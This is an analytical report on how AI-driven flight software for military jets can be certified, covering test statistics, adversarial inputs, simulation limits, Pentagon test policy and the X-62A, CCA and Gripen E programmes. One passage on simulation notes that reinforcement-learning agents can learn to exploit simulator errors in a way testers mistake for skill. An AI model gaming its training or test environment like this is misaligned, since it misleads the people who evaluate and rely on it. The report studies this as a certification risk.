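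The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety favours existing standards where they work. The GE study does not represent FAA policy. No military authority appears to have adopted the draft standard as a requirement, although the British regulator refers developers to civil work. *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems* (Capdevila Llompart, 2023) found that military efforts lagged behind civil ones. It applied EASA's objectives to a camera system for air-to-air refuelling and proposed a NATO agreement to fill the gaps. A programme could borrow the civil methods for data and testing now, but it would have to make its own case that they are strong enough for a flight-critical function.

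### Overarching Properties

The FAA and NASA are considering another route for software that existing standards don't suit. Instead of listing activities, it asks the developer to show that a product has three properties, which the NASA researcher Michael Holloway defined in 2019:

- **Intent:** the specified behaviour is what the people who need the system actually want.
- **Correctness:** the product behaves as specified under foreseeable operating conditions.
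- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the specification does not call for does no unacceptable harm.

Paul and colleagues use these properties for the runway network and allow the rest of the aircraft to follow the existing standards. Their sample requirement includes the angle to the centreline but not the distance from it, a gap that a review of intent could reveal. For correctness, they require separate data sets for development and final assessment, so that the developers cannot tune the network to pass.

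Innocuity is the hardest property to show. Engineers can search ordinary software for code that serves no requirement, but they can't label some of a network's weights as surplus. Paul and colleagues instead list the ways the network could contribute to an accident and require a protection against each, either in the component or downstream. They count a wrong answer to an unfamiliar but valid image as one of these failures, even though some such errors are normal for a network, so their design needs three cameras. They concede that proving the list complete is hard.

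Unlike DO-178C, the Overarching Properties make the reasoning explicit and leave the choice of activities to the developer. That freedom suits a technology whose methods are still changing, but reviewers have no agreed minimum to require. Paul and colleagues do not yet know how to quantify a network's failure probability or how to test efficiently whether its data are representative. Developers using AMLAS need answers to the same questions, so changing the form of the argument does not remove the need for better evidence.

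### When an enemy chooses the inputs

To support the runway network's safety, Paul and colleagues require training data that cover all known "non-adversarial" variations. That may be adequate for a civil airport, where few people try to deceive a landing aircraft, but in war the enemy can change which inputs the network receives and how often.

Suppose a network misreads 1% of clear images and 60% of smoky ones. If 1% of the test images contain smoke, its measured error rate is about 1.6%. If the enemy then lays smoke across half the approaches, the rate rises to about 30%, even though the network has not changed. The test results were accurate, but only for the proportion of smoky images in the test.

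An enemy who finds one image that the network always gets wrong can try to reproduce it on every approach. In the shrunken runway images, 16 bright pixels determine the value of each 256-pixel box, so lamps or reflective strips beside the runway could produce nearly the same values as a painted line. Three cameras would offer little protection if all of them picked up the same false line.

Jamming works less directly. An aircraft that loses GPS may have to rely on its camera in weather where the designers had expected GPS to be available. Tests of the camera in good weather would then provide little evidence of how it performs on the flights where it matters most. New tactics can have a similar effect. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) assessed a network that identifies military and civilian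 vehicles from the air. The monitoring detected a shift in the data when the system encountered vehicles or conditions missing from its training set. The robustness tests included blur, noise and partly hidden vehicles, but no deliberate deception.

Developers could train a filter to reject images unlike those in the training data. Paul and colleagues include one in their design, but list the definition of an abnormal image as an unsolved problem. An enemy could also attack the filter by dazzling all three cameras, which might cause it to reject every image. Paul and colleagues rate the loss of steering data during landing as catastrophic, the same rating they give false data.

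Adding a second, different kind of sensor probably protects better, because the enemy would have to deceive both sensors at once. For example, radar reflectors or a buried cable could mark the runway independently of its paint, though only at bases that had them. Proofs can also help, because they cover every input within set limits, however rare. But Julian and Kochenderfer's horizontal proof covers only slower intruders that barely turn, and an enemy has no reason to stay within those limits.

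Tests by a team trying to deceive the network would provide more relevant evidence than a larger set of ordinary images. They can reveal weaknesses, but they can't show that a more inventive enemy would find no others. The safety case should therefore state which kinds of deception and jamming it covers, and name someone with the authority to withdraw the clearance when intelligence reports a new kind. Sridhar and colleagues found that their project lacked a structured process for updates after certification. In a flight-critical system, retraining would require new data, new independent tests and another check of the installed network. Until then, commanders would have to do without the function or accept a risk that the existing evidence does not measure.

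## What testing and flight hours can prove

Flight testing exercises the real aircraft, with its network, sensors and guard working together, so it can expose problems that the engineers' arguments missed. A long record without failures is evidence that failures are rare. But to show that failures are as rare as air forces want, the record has to be far longer than any test programme.

### What a clean record shows

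Suppose an aircraft fails at a constant rate of λ per flying hour. The chance that it flies T hours without a failure is

$$P(\text{no failure}) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

To find the highest rate that still fits a clean record reasonably well, testers set this chance to 5% and solve for λ:

$$\lambda_{95} = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

Statisticians call 3/T the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after T flight hours without a failure, because an aircraft with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of flying that long without one.

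| Failure-free hours | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 hours |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion hours |

Thirty failure-free hours therefore support a bound of only about 0.1 failures per hour. An agent that crashed once every 100 hours on average would fly 30 hours without a crash 74% of the time. A fleet of 100 jets, each flying 300 hours a year, would take 10 years to collect 300,000 hours and 100,000 years to collect 3 billion. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/T, so the fleet would then need about 470,000 hours to support the claim of 1 failure in 100,000 hours.

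The test hours also have to be representative of later use. If a tenth of combat flying takes place under GPS jamming and none of the testing did, a test record with no failures puts no upper bound on the aircraft's failure rate under jamming.

### Why nobody can test for one in a billion

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a requirement of one failure in a billion 10-hour missions. A system that just meets this requirement runs for 10 billion hours, on average, before it fails. Observing one failure would therefore take about 1.14 million years with a single test unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units running in parallel.

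In a common alternative, engineers fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of its inputs after the first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs. But the last of those faults would appear so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years at 10 inputs a second, a typical minimum rate for a flight control system.

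Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this kind of debugging slows down. The faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so those that remain rarely cause failures, and removing each one helps less. In data from a command and control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures at that point, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

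They also asked what someone with no other knowledge of a system should conclude from a clean record. On their model of complete ignorance, the chance of surviving another t hours after T hours without failure is

$$P = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

After 30 clean hours, the chance of a clean two-hour sortie is 94%, but the chance of another 30 clean hours is only 50%. The record may justify the next test flight over an empty range, but it is weak evidence of how the system will perform over years of service.

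Both papers show only that testing could not confirm such high reliability, not that software can't achieve it. The requirement is not absurd. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one failure in 30 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, yet recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

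### Adding other evidence

Engineers usually know more than that model assumes. They may have proofs, a hazard analysis and experience with similar aircraft, and Bayesian statistics can combine this prior evidence with the test record. The usual method requires a complete prior distribution, which states how likely each possible failure rate was before the tests. Engineers can seldom justify that much detail, and an optimistic prior could determine the result whatever the tests show.

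In conservative Bayesian inference, the engineer states only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 (*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 2020). The method then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with that belief gives the least favourable answer. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) applied a version of it to self-driving cars, for which road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles.

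Suppose a programme wants 95% confidence that an uncrewed jet fails less than once in 1,000 hours. Before the flights, its engineers are 90% confident that the true rate is no more than 1 in 10,000. Assume also that the rate is constant, the flights are representative and independent, and none of them ends in failure. In the worst case, the engineers' 90% all sits at exactly 1 in 10,000, and the other 10% sits just above 1 in 1,000, where a bad aircraft is hardest to tell from a good one. Confidence after T hours is then

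$$C = \frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon T}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon T} + (1-\theta)e^{-bT}}$$

where θ is the prior confidence of 0.9, ε is 1 in 10,000 and b is 1 in 1,000. C reaches 95% after about 830 hours, compared with 3,000 hours for the calculation without prior evidence. The answer depends heavily on θ:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
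| 50% | 3,300 |
| 80% | 1,700 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 94% | 210 |

Thirty flight hours without a failure raise a prior confidence of 90% only to 90.2%. A reviewer should therefore spend more time on the basis for the 90% than on the flight log. If it rested only on the developers' track record, a formula in Littlewood and Strigini implies that they would need eight earlier products, all successful and all similar enough to count. No maker of learned flight controllers is likely to have that record, so the prior confidence would have to rest mainly on the proofs, hazard analysis and component tests.

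The assumption that flights are independent can also fail. If testers fly nearly the same intercept 100 times, they may learn little after the first. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that even a small doubt about independence eventually undermines the confidence gained from a run with no failures. A few isolated failures can instead let confidence keep growing, presumably because they suggest that the tests are not all repeating one another.

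### Asking less of the tests

A guard can reduce the number of test hours needed. Suppose the limit is one accident in a million hours, which would take 3 million failure-free hours to show directly. If the controller issues an unsafe command no more than once in 1,000 hours, and the guard fails to stop no more than one unsafe command in 1,000, the combined accident rate is within the limit. Testers could support the first figure with 3,000 hours free of unsafe commands and the second with 3,000 interventions without a failure. This would give at least 90% confidence that both bounds hold.

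Testers can collect interventions much faster than flight hours because they can provoke them. By the same formula, the 1,670 failure-free recoveries in Auto-GCAS's 103 development flights support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 560 activations. At that pace, 3,000 recoveries would take about 185 flights.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of the controller and the guard leaves out faults that they share. Littlewood and Strigini report that separately written programs fail together more often than chance would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for any program. Butler and Finelli add that experiments can't establish that failures are independent when failure rates are very low. To show by testing alone that shared failures occur less than once in a million hours, the programme would need the 3 million hours it was trying to avoid. The evidence about shared failures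 therefore has to come from analysing the design, for example by tracing which sensors the controller and guard share.

A more limited safety claim can also be easier to support with test hours. If a learned function is on for only 1% of flying time, a limit of one failure in 100,000 flying hours allows one failure in 1,000 hours of use. A narrow operating domain makes it more plausible that the test hours cover the conditions the aircraft will meet, though the 3/T formula stays the same. The permitted failure rate can also be higher for an uncrewed jet flying over an empty range. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends that the Pentagon adapt its test safety policies to uncrewed aircraft, because their failures endanger people differently. Testers could then fly closer to the conditions in which they expect the software to fail.

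### When the software changes

These calculations hold only if the software stays the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test results as evidence for a reliability claim only if they come from the same version. A team that flies 10 hours a week and retrains its network every week never has more than 10 hours on any version, which supports a bound of 0.3 failures per hour.

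Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix from operating experience is to run the new version for a long time. Zhao and colleagues studied 51 months of public road tests by the self-driving car company Waymo, which kept updating its software throughout. They fitted trend models to how often human drivers took over, and suggest that such models could help plan tests, a more modest use than proving the latest version safe.

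To carry old hours forward, engineers need an argument about what changed. One approach is to replay the recorded sensor data through the new version. If it gives the same command at every step, it would have flown the same flights, and the old hours count for it as well. If it behaves differently at some point, a new failure can arise from there. In general,

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} \le \lambda_{\text{old}} + d$$

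where d is the rate at which the new version first departs from what the old one would have done. If that happens about once in 50 hours, the old record can't show that the new version fails less often than once in 50 hours, unless engineers can also show that the different commands were safe.

This argument suits a small change to conventional code. Retraining a network, however, may change every weight and therefore almost every command slightly. Engineers might show that a difference of, say, 0.05 g is harmless, but small differences add up until the aircraft is no longer where the recording places it. From then on, the engineers need a simulator. They also have to keep the recordings out of the training data. Otherwise, the new network may reproduce the old flights well because it has learned those particular flights.

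*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites research on using operating data from before a change to predict reliability after it, given some prior confidence that the software is free of faults. That confidence would be hard to justify for a neural network, which normally gets some inputs wrong.

### When simulated hours count

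Butler and Finelli doubted that testers could run flight control software much faster than real time. Computing power is less of an obstacle now. If 10,000 processors each simulated flight at 100 times real speed, they would log 3 billion hours in 125 days. What those hours prove depends on how well the simulator matches the aircraft and its surroundings:

$$\lambda_{\text{real}} \le \lambda_{\text{sim}} + m$$

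Here m is the rate at which real flights encounter something the simulator gets wrong by enough to matter. If engineers compare 300 hours of flight with the simulator's predictions and find no important difference, m could still be as high as 1 in 100 hours by the 3/T formula. Three billion simulated hours without a failure would make the first term negligible, but the bound would remain 1 in 100 hours.

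Physics can strengthen the claim that m is small. Engineers understand the lift on an F-16 in ordinary flight well enough to trust a model between the points they have measured, but they have much less basis for trusting models of jet wash, sensor clutter or an enemy pilot's tactics. Validation therefore has to cover the states and disturbances that matter to the claim, and show that the simulator reproduces dangerous behaviour as well as average behaviour. Agents trained by reinforcement learning need particular care, because training can reward them for exploiting the simulator's errors. If testers use the same simulator, they will mistake that exploitation for skill.

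A program that searches for rare events might adjust the wind, the other aircraft's path and the sensor delay to push the jet towards a collision. In an afternoon, it can find a failure that random flying would not produce in years. But 10,000 searches without a collision do not give an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the probability of a collision in real flight, because the program doesn't test conditions in the proportions in which they occur there.

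Engineers can sometimes recover a rate by correcting for those proportions, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose one landing in 100,000 meets a severe gust. Instead of simulating 100,000 landings to see one, they simulate 1,000 landings that all have the gust, and 50 end in a crash. The estimated rate of crashes from severe gusts is

$$\frac{50}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = \frac{1}{2{,}000{,}000} \text{ per landing}$$

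The estimate is only as accurate as the figure for how often such gusts occur, and it leaves out every danger the engineers did not think to simulate.

Test flights have already shown some of the gaps. The X-62A's measured load factor overshot a limit that its simplified model stayed within. Search, a test pilot, describes a larger gap between the dogfighting flights and combat. The agents received the opponent's state directly, as fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors may produce megabits of data a second. Warning receivers report threats that aren't there, and infrared cameras lose targets that lack contrast against the sky. Without GPS, an aircraft's estimate of its own position can drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. The infrared intercepts of 2026 began to close the sensor gap, but the target was a crewed jet taking part in the test rather than an enemy trying to hide.

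### American test policy

The Pentagon distinguishes developmental testing, which helps engineers find and fix problems, from operational testing, which checks whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions. Its *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets the rules for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which networks learn from labelled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning until test procedures mature, so it would not cover the learned part of an agent like those that flew the X-62A and XQ-58A.

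For the systems it covers, the manual requires an independent set of test data that the developers never see. The set must represent operational conditions, share no examples with the training data and include unfamiliar conditions. Test plans must state when and how often developers retrain each model, and what retesting follows. The programme manager must define what would trigger new operational tests after the system enters service. Testers must also support ways of returning to an earlier version, which is useful because that version still has its own test record.

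Simulations must go through formal verification, validation and accreditation, with attention to how faithfully they represent the system and its environment. The manual leaves each test organisation to decide how much testing is adequate. That is understandable because the amount varies so much, but it means a programme can't cite the manual as evidence that its 30 or 3,000 hours are enough.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that an autonomous system may face billions to trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, traffic and threats, and that repeating identical test points will not characterise it. Because no single method is sufficient, it recommends combining simulation, formal analysis, live flights and run-time assurance in one assurance argument, but it does not claim that these methods guarantee success.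 The department's companion *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers AI-enabled systems more generally.

Binding policy does not yet reflect this advice. *GAO Calls on DOW to Modernize Weapon System Testing Policies* (Jamison, 2025) reports that the GAO, Congress's audit office, found that policies did not adequately provide for iterative testing or digital twins, which are detailed virtual copies of a system, and made 13 recommendations. Iterative testing matters especially for learned software because each retraining changes the software, and without new tests, the only results are for the earlier version.

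The office that oversees operational testing has shrunk. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut staff and drop work not required by law. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows civilian posts falling from 89 to 30 within a month, then rising to 45 by January 2026. The air warfare group went from 14 posts to 4, then up to 6. The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because some had finished testing or ended.

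Remaining staff told the GAO that they had to cover more programmes, some outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office oversees only 15 of roughly 110 programmes in the middle tier, a fast acquisition route. This affects AI directly because the office must approve exceptions to Manual 5000.101 for the programmes on its list.

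In *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (Defense One, 2025), former officials said the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. The services still run their own tests, and airworthiness officials still have to approve each aircraft. But an independent reviewer is well placed to ask whether test hours were representative or a simulator was valid, questions that a programme under pressure to deliver has less reason to raise.

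Outsiders can also check less now, because the office has moved its annual reports behind a login that requires a Defense Department access card, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said adversaries could use AI to compile American weaknesses from the reports. That is a real concern, but removing reports that had been public for years does little about copies adversaries already hold.

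## Two approvals compared: the X-62A and the Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force does not appear to have published an assurance case for either the X-62A or the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), but testers, officials and manufacturers have described both programmes in enough detail to reconstruct most of each argument. Both aircraft must be safe even though an unverified AI agent decides how they fly. The X-62A relies on an old protection system and a human pilot for this. The CCA has nobody on board, so its safety depends on flight software from the aircraft's maker.

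### Why testers could call the X-62A flights low risk

When the X-62A nears one of its more than 200 limits, a safety trip disconnects the agent, steadies the jet and hands control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray of the Test Pilot School told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" and then slowly improve. A safety pilot presumably has to learn when to leave the system alone. The pilots can also disengage the agent themselves by independent means (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*).

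Testers could therefore rate the flights as low risk without verifying the agent. They had to be confident that the trips and the pilot would save the jet whatever the agent commanded, and that these interventions would not be so frequent that they became a danger themselves.

The approval also stayed valid when the agent changed. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that during the December 2022 flights, engineers switched between DARPA's dogfighting agents and the laboratory's own long-range combat agents in minutes. An official on the laboratory's programme said the safety trips let the team update an agent and fly it again within hours, without airworthiness problems.

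Written out as an assurance case, the argument needs at least these steps:

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| The trips watch more than 200 limits and have protected the jet since the late 1990s | Public |
| The 2022 upgrade of the jet left the trips unchanged | Public |
| No later software change affected the trips | Inferred |
| The limits cover every way an agent could lose control of the jet or overstress it | Inferred |
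| A pilot can disengage the agent independently | Public |
| After a trip, the pilot can always recover the jet and land it | Inferred |
| Test procedures keep the jet clear of other aircraft | Partly public |

The assumption about later software changes has had too little attention. Kohler reports that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. According to Aerospace America, the team often made changes overnight and uploaded them while the jet was taxiing or already airborne. A change inside an agent does not weaken the argument, which already treats the agent as untrusted, but a change elsewhere could disable a trip, move its threshold or supply it with false data. Gray says the school did not change the trips, but a full case would also list what the changed lines did and show that none of them could affect the trips indirectly.

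### The dogfights and the missile-evasion tests

In September 2023, agents flew the X-62A against a crewed F-16 for the first time. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the speed at which they were closing, and one had turned straight at the other, the time to impact would have been

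$$t = \frac{2{,}000 \text{ ft}}{1{,}760 \text{ ft/s}} \approx 1.1 \text{ s}$$

In the earlier steep-dive example, the attentive pilot needed three seconds to take over and recover, so a safety pilot probably could not have corrected a wrong turn at the closest point. The trips may not have helped either. The Air Current describes them as keeping the aircraft within a safe operating envelope, but a jet can hit another without exceeding its own limits on speed, load factor or angle of attack.

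The way the team set up each engagement must have provided most of the protection against a collision. The gradual build-up is public knowledge. The team probably also set rules for the geometry of each attack and had the F-16 pilot ready to turn away early. Both measures are inferences, but any competent test team would have wanted them.

The safety pilots never had to take over in the dogfights, but this adds little to the case for the trips, because a trip is tested only when it has to act. The evidence for the trips comes mainly from more than two decades of flying with other experimental controllers, which may have made different mistakes from those a neural network makes.

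The first flights also showed the benefit of a safety argument that did not depend on the agents. DARPA reported no major problems in December 2022 but some differences from the results in simulation. Because the X-62A's safety argument did not require the agents to fly as they had in the simulator, these differences could be used as data for the next version and were not each a reason to stop.

Lockheed Martin's missile-evasion agents, announced in February 2026, relied on the same protections. According to The Aviationist, students at the Test Pilot School defined the scenario, engineers trained the agents in hours on billions of simulated missions, and the Have Remy project then flew more than 100 test points. The scenario required manoeuvres at the limits of the jet's flight envelope, which makes the trips more important but also puts them in conflict with the agent's purpose. The best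 escape from a missile may lie just beyond a limit, and a trip halfway through a real evasion would leave the jet steady and predictable when that was most dangerous. Because the missiles in these tests were simulated, a trip meant only that a test point had to be repeated.

*Have Remy* also tested monitoring algorithms that check whether an agent flies the real jet the same way it flew the simulated one. On an uncrewed aircraft, such a monitor could signal that the agent has met something unfamiliar. It would not catch dangerous behavior the agent learned in the simulator, because the agent would behave the same way in both places.

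All this supports the fairly narrow claim that an unverified agent can fly the X-62A at no more risk than an ordinary F-16 flight, provided it flies over the Edwards range, the trips work, a trained safety pilot is aboard and the test procedures are in force. Kohler's article presents the dogfights as proof that non-deterministic AI can be used safely in aerospace, which is too broad unless it means AI with protections as strong as these.

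### Taking out the safety pilot

Engineers could install the same trips on an uncrewed jet, but a trip hands control to a person, and there would be nobody to take it. Another system would have to steady the jet, which is the easy part, and then navigate, avoid traffic, judge whether the agent can be re-engaged, and land.

Suppose an agent causes a trip once in 20 flying hours. In 1,000 hours of flying, the X-62A would lose 50 test points. If the same agent tripped at the same rate on an uncrewed jet whose automatic backup brought it home after 99 trips out of 100, the air force would lose one jet every 2,000 hours. That is 500 times the loss rate implied by the British benchmarks for combat aircraft. The difference between the two cases comes entirely from what happens after a trip.

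A remote operator is a poor substitute for a pilot on board, because the data link adds delay and an enemy can jam it. The X-62A's low-risk rating therefore can't be evidence that the CCA is safe, even though Shield AI supplied one of the X-62A's dogfighting agents and now supplies software for the CCA. The X-62A's approval did not cover the agents, though Shield AI's engineers may have learned a great deal about them from the flights.

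### How the CCA divides its software

The first CCA aircraft are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. Each has two main bodies of software, the flight autonomy and the mission autonomy. The aircraft's maker writes the flight autonomy. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, the Air Force's acquisition head for fighters, described it as "the basic things that make sure that the aircraft flies and it's safe". The mission autonomy, often from another company, is the AI pilot, which turns a human's broad instructions into commands for the flight autonomy.

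The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) standardises the connection between the two. The government owns it, so no vendor can lock the others out. The aircraft's maker has to integrate the mission software, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. Anduril can therefore be responsible for connecting a competitor's mission software to its own jet.

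In February 2026, a ground operator used Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software to direct a YFQ-42A for more than four hours, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight*. Later that month, a YFQ-44A flew a series of test points under Shield AI's Hivemind, switched in the air to Anduril's own Lattice, and repeated the points, according to ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril* (2026). These flights are good evidence that the interface works.

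How quickly software can move between aircraft is less clear. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* promises exchanges in hours rather than months, but Shield AI's Ben Bradley told Air & Space Forces Magazine that integration takes weeks. Both could be right if the software loads quickly but takes longer to check on the new aircraft.

The Air Force's claims about safety have also grown stronger. In May 2025, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* said A-GRA "minimizes" the airworthiness impact of new capability. By July 2026, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* promised rapid updates to mission software "without impacting airworthiness". The earlier wording allows for some fresh review after an update, while the later wording implies that no update to the AI pilot, however bad, can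 make the aircraft unfit to fly. The X-62A team made almost the same claim for its agents, but with a safety pilot aboard, which the Collaborative Combat Aircraft lacks.

### What separation requires

The stronger claim holds only if a fault in the mission software cannot stop or corrupt the flight software, a property engineers call partitioning. If the flight software has to move the control surfaces every 20 milliseconds and shares a processor with the AI pilot, a planning calculation that runs for 100 milliseconds without interruption makes the flight software miss five updates. Designers can reserve time and memory for the flight software, or give it its own computer. They still have to trace what the two systems share, such as power, cooling and navigation data. Good evidence would include tests in which engineers hang the mission software, flood the interface with messages and cut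 the power to one side.

The flight software also has to keep the jet safe under any sequence of commands. The hazard analysis of the XQ-58A found that checking each command individually is not enough. ASTM's standard for run-time assurance includes a machine-learning autopilot among its worked examples, so the method is available. Public accounts do not make clear which commands the CCA's flight software rejects.

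Collisions are the hardest case. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, compared the AI pilots with students who first have to show that they can stay in their airspace and avoid other aircraft. That suggests the mission software handles at least part of collision avoidance. If it handles all of it, the mission software is flight-critical whenever a crewed jet is nearby, regardless of which side of the interface it is on, and an update to it could kill someone. To rule this out, the flight software would need its own way of locating other aircraft and its own authority to turn away from them.

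Finally, both sides need to make the same assumptions about the aircraft. A turning jet follows a circle of radius

$$R = \frac{V^2}{g\sqrt{n^2-1}}$$

where V is its speed, n its load factor and g the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose an AI pilot developed on a jet that can sustain 5 g moves to one that can sustain only 3 g. Both fly at 600 feet per second, straight towards an airspace boundary 3,000 feet away.

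| Load factor | Distance needed to turn parallel to the boundary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 g | 2,280 ft | Stays inside by 720 ft |
| 3 g | 3,950 ft | Crosses by 950 ft |

The jet could still leave its airspace even if every message had the right format and units. A standard interface can include a field for the available load factor, but it can't ensure that the number is correct or that it changes when the jet takes on fuel or weapons.

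The reconstructed argument for the CCA therefore rests on more inference than the one for the X-62A:

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| The AI pilot flies the jet through the maker's flight software | Public |
| A fault in the AI pilot cannot disable the flight software | Implied by Air Force statements, without published evidence |
| The flight software keeps the jet safe under any sequence of commands | Inferred |
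| The flight software can avoid other aircraft without the AI pilot | Unknown |
| Both sides use correct data about the jet's weight, performance and limits | Inferred |
| The flight software itself flies the jet correctly | Public claim, but a crash in April 2026 exposed an error |

### Helsing's agent on the Gripen E

Saab, the Swedish manufacturer, has flown an AI agent on a fighter that has both separated software and a pilot. Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, a Gripen E made three flights with Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing. According to Saab, the pilot gave Centaur control, and it manoeuvred the jet in mock combat beyond visual range and cued the pilot to fire. On the third flight, the opponent was a real Gripen D.

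Saab designed the Gripen E so that engineers can change its tactical software without revisiting the flight-critical software. A-GRA uses the same idea, but Saab applied it within one company's aircraft. The Gripen E is also a production fighter, whereas the X-62A is a test aircraft built to host unusual controllers. In those respects, the Swedish flights are the closer precedent for the CCA. But the pilot in the cockpit could take back control, so the flights do not show that separating the software is enough without a pilot aboard. A pilot also usually has more time to notice a bad decision in long-range combat, when the opponent is tens of miles away, than in a dogfight.

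### The crash of 6 April 2026

A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026. It was a total loss, but nobody was hurt. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) reports that a safety review attributed the crash to an autopilot miscalculation involving the jet's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software, unnamed technical authorities endorsed the changes, and YFQ-42A flights had resumed by 21 May.

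According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*, the autopilot is part of the flight autonomy and separate from the AI pilots. The error was therefore in the layer that is supposed to keep the jet safe when the AI pilot makes a mistake, and using a different AI pilot would not have corrected it.

An autopilot needs the weight and centre of gravity to know how strongly the jet will respond to its controls. As a rough rule, before feedback corrects the result,

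$$\Delta n_{\text{actual}} \approx \Delta n_{\text{wanted}} \times \frac{W_{\text{assumed}}\, d_{\text{assumed}}}{W_{\text{actual}}\, d_{\text{actual}}}$$

where Δn is the change in load factor, W the weight, and d the distance from the centre of gravity back to the point at which the jet would need no extra elevator to pull up. Suppose the autopilot assumes that d is 30 centimetres when it is really 10, and has the weight right. It asks for an extra 1 g and gets 3. Soon after take-off, when a jet is slow, a pull like that could stall it, and there is little height in which to recover. This is an illustration of why the error is dangerous, not an account of how the YFQ-42A crashed.

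The same kind of mistake made the altitude guard fail in the earlier example, where the proof was correct but assumed a lighter jet than the real one. It can also spread across the interface to the AI pilot. If the flight software uses the wrong weight, any limits it calculates from that weight will be wrong too, and an AI pilot that relies on those limits may plan manoeuvres the jet can't fly.

General Atomics president David Alexander says in Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* that the fault was in a new, high-performance autopilot the company had developed for the YFQ-42A. The aircraft had first flown only the previous August. This is an important difference from the X-62A, whose trips had been in use for more than 20 years when the first agent flew. A new autopilot isn't trustworthy just because it is conventional software, and the YFQ-42A's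 design relies on it at least as much as the X-62A team relied on its trips.

The Air Force drew a more positive lesson. Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* quotes Helfrich as saying that the response "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". He is right up to a point, because the jet had no crew, it came down in the desert, and the programme found a serious fault before any squadron depended on the aircraft. Losing an uncrewed prototype may be cheaper than the years of analysis that would have prevented the loss.

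This argument justifies accepting the crash, but it does not make the flight software more reliable. The repair removed one known error. Reviewers also need to know why analysis, simulation and ground testing missed the error, since weight and balance is one of the oldest hazards in aviation and an obvious thing to check. If a gap in the process let it through, the same gap may have let through other errors. The joint review may have answered this, but the public statements cover only the cause and the repair.

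The crash also weakens the claim that vendors can update their AI pilots without worrying about the aircraft's safety. Air & Space Forces Magazine had made that claim only weeks earlier, on the grounds that the aircraft's flight software was "already settled", but the repair changed that software. Anyone relying on tests of an AI pilot with the old autopilot must now argue that the results still apply to the new one. Separation therefore has to ensure that changes to either the AI pilot or the flight software don't invalidate the evidence for the other.

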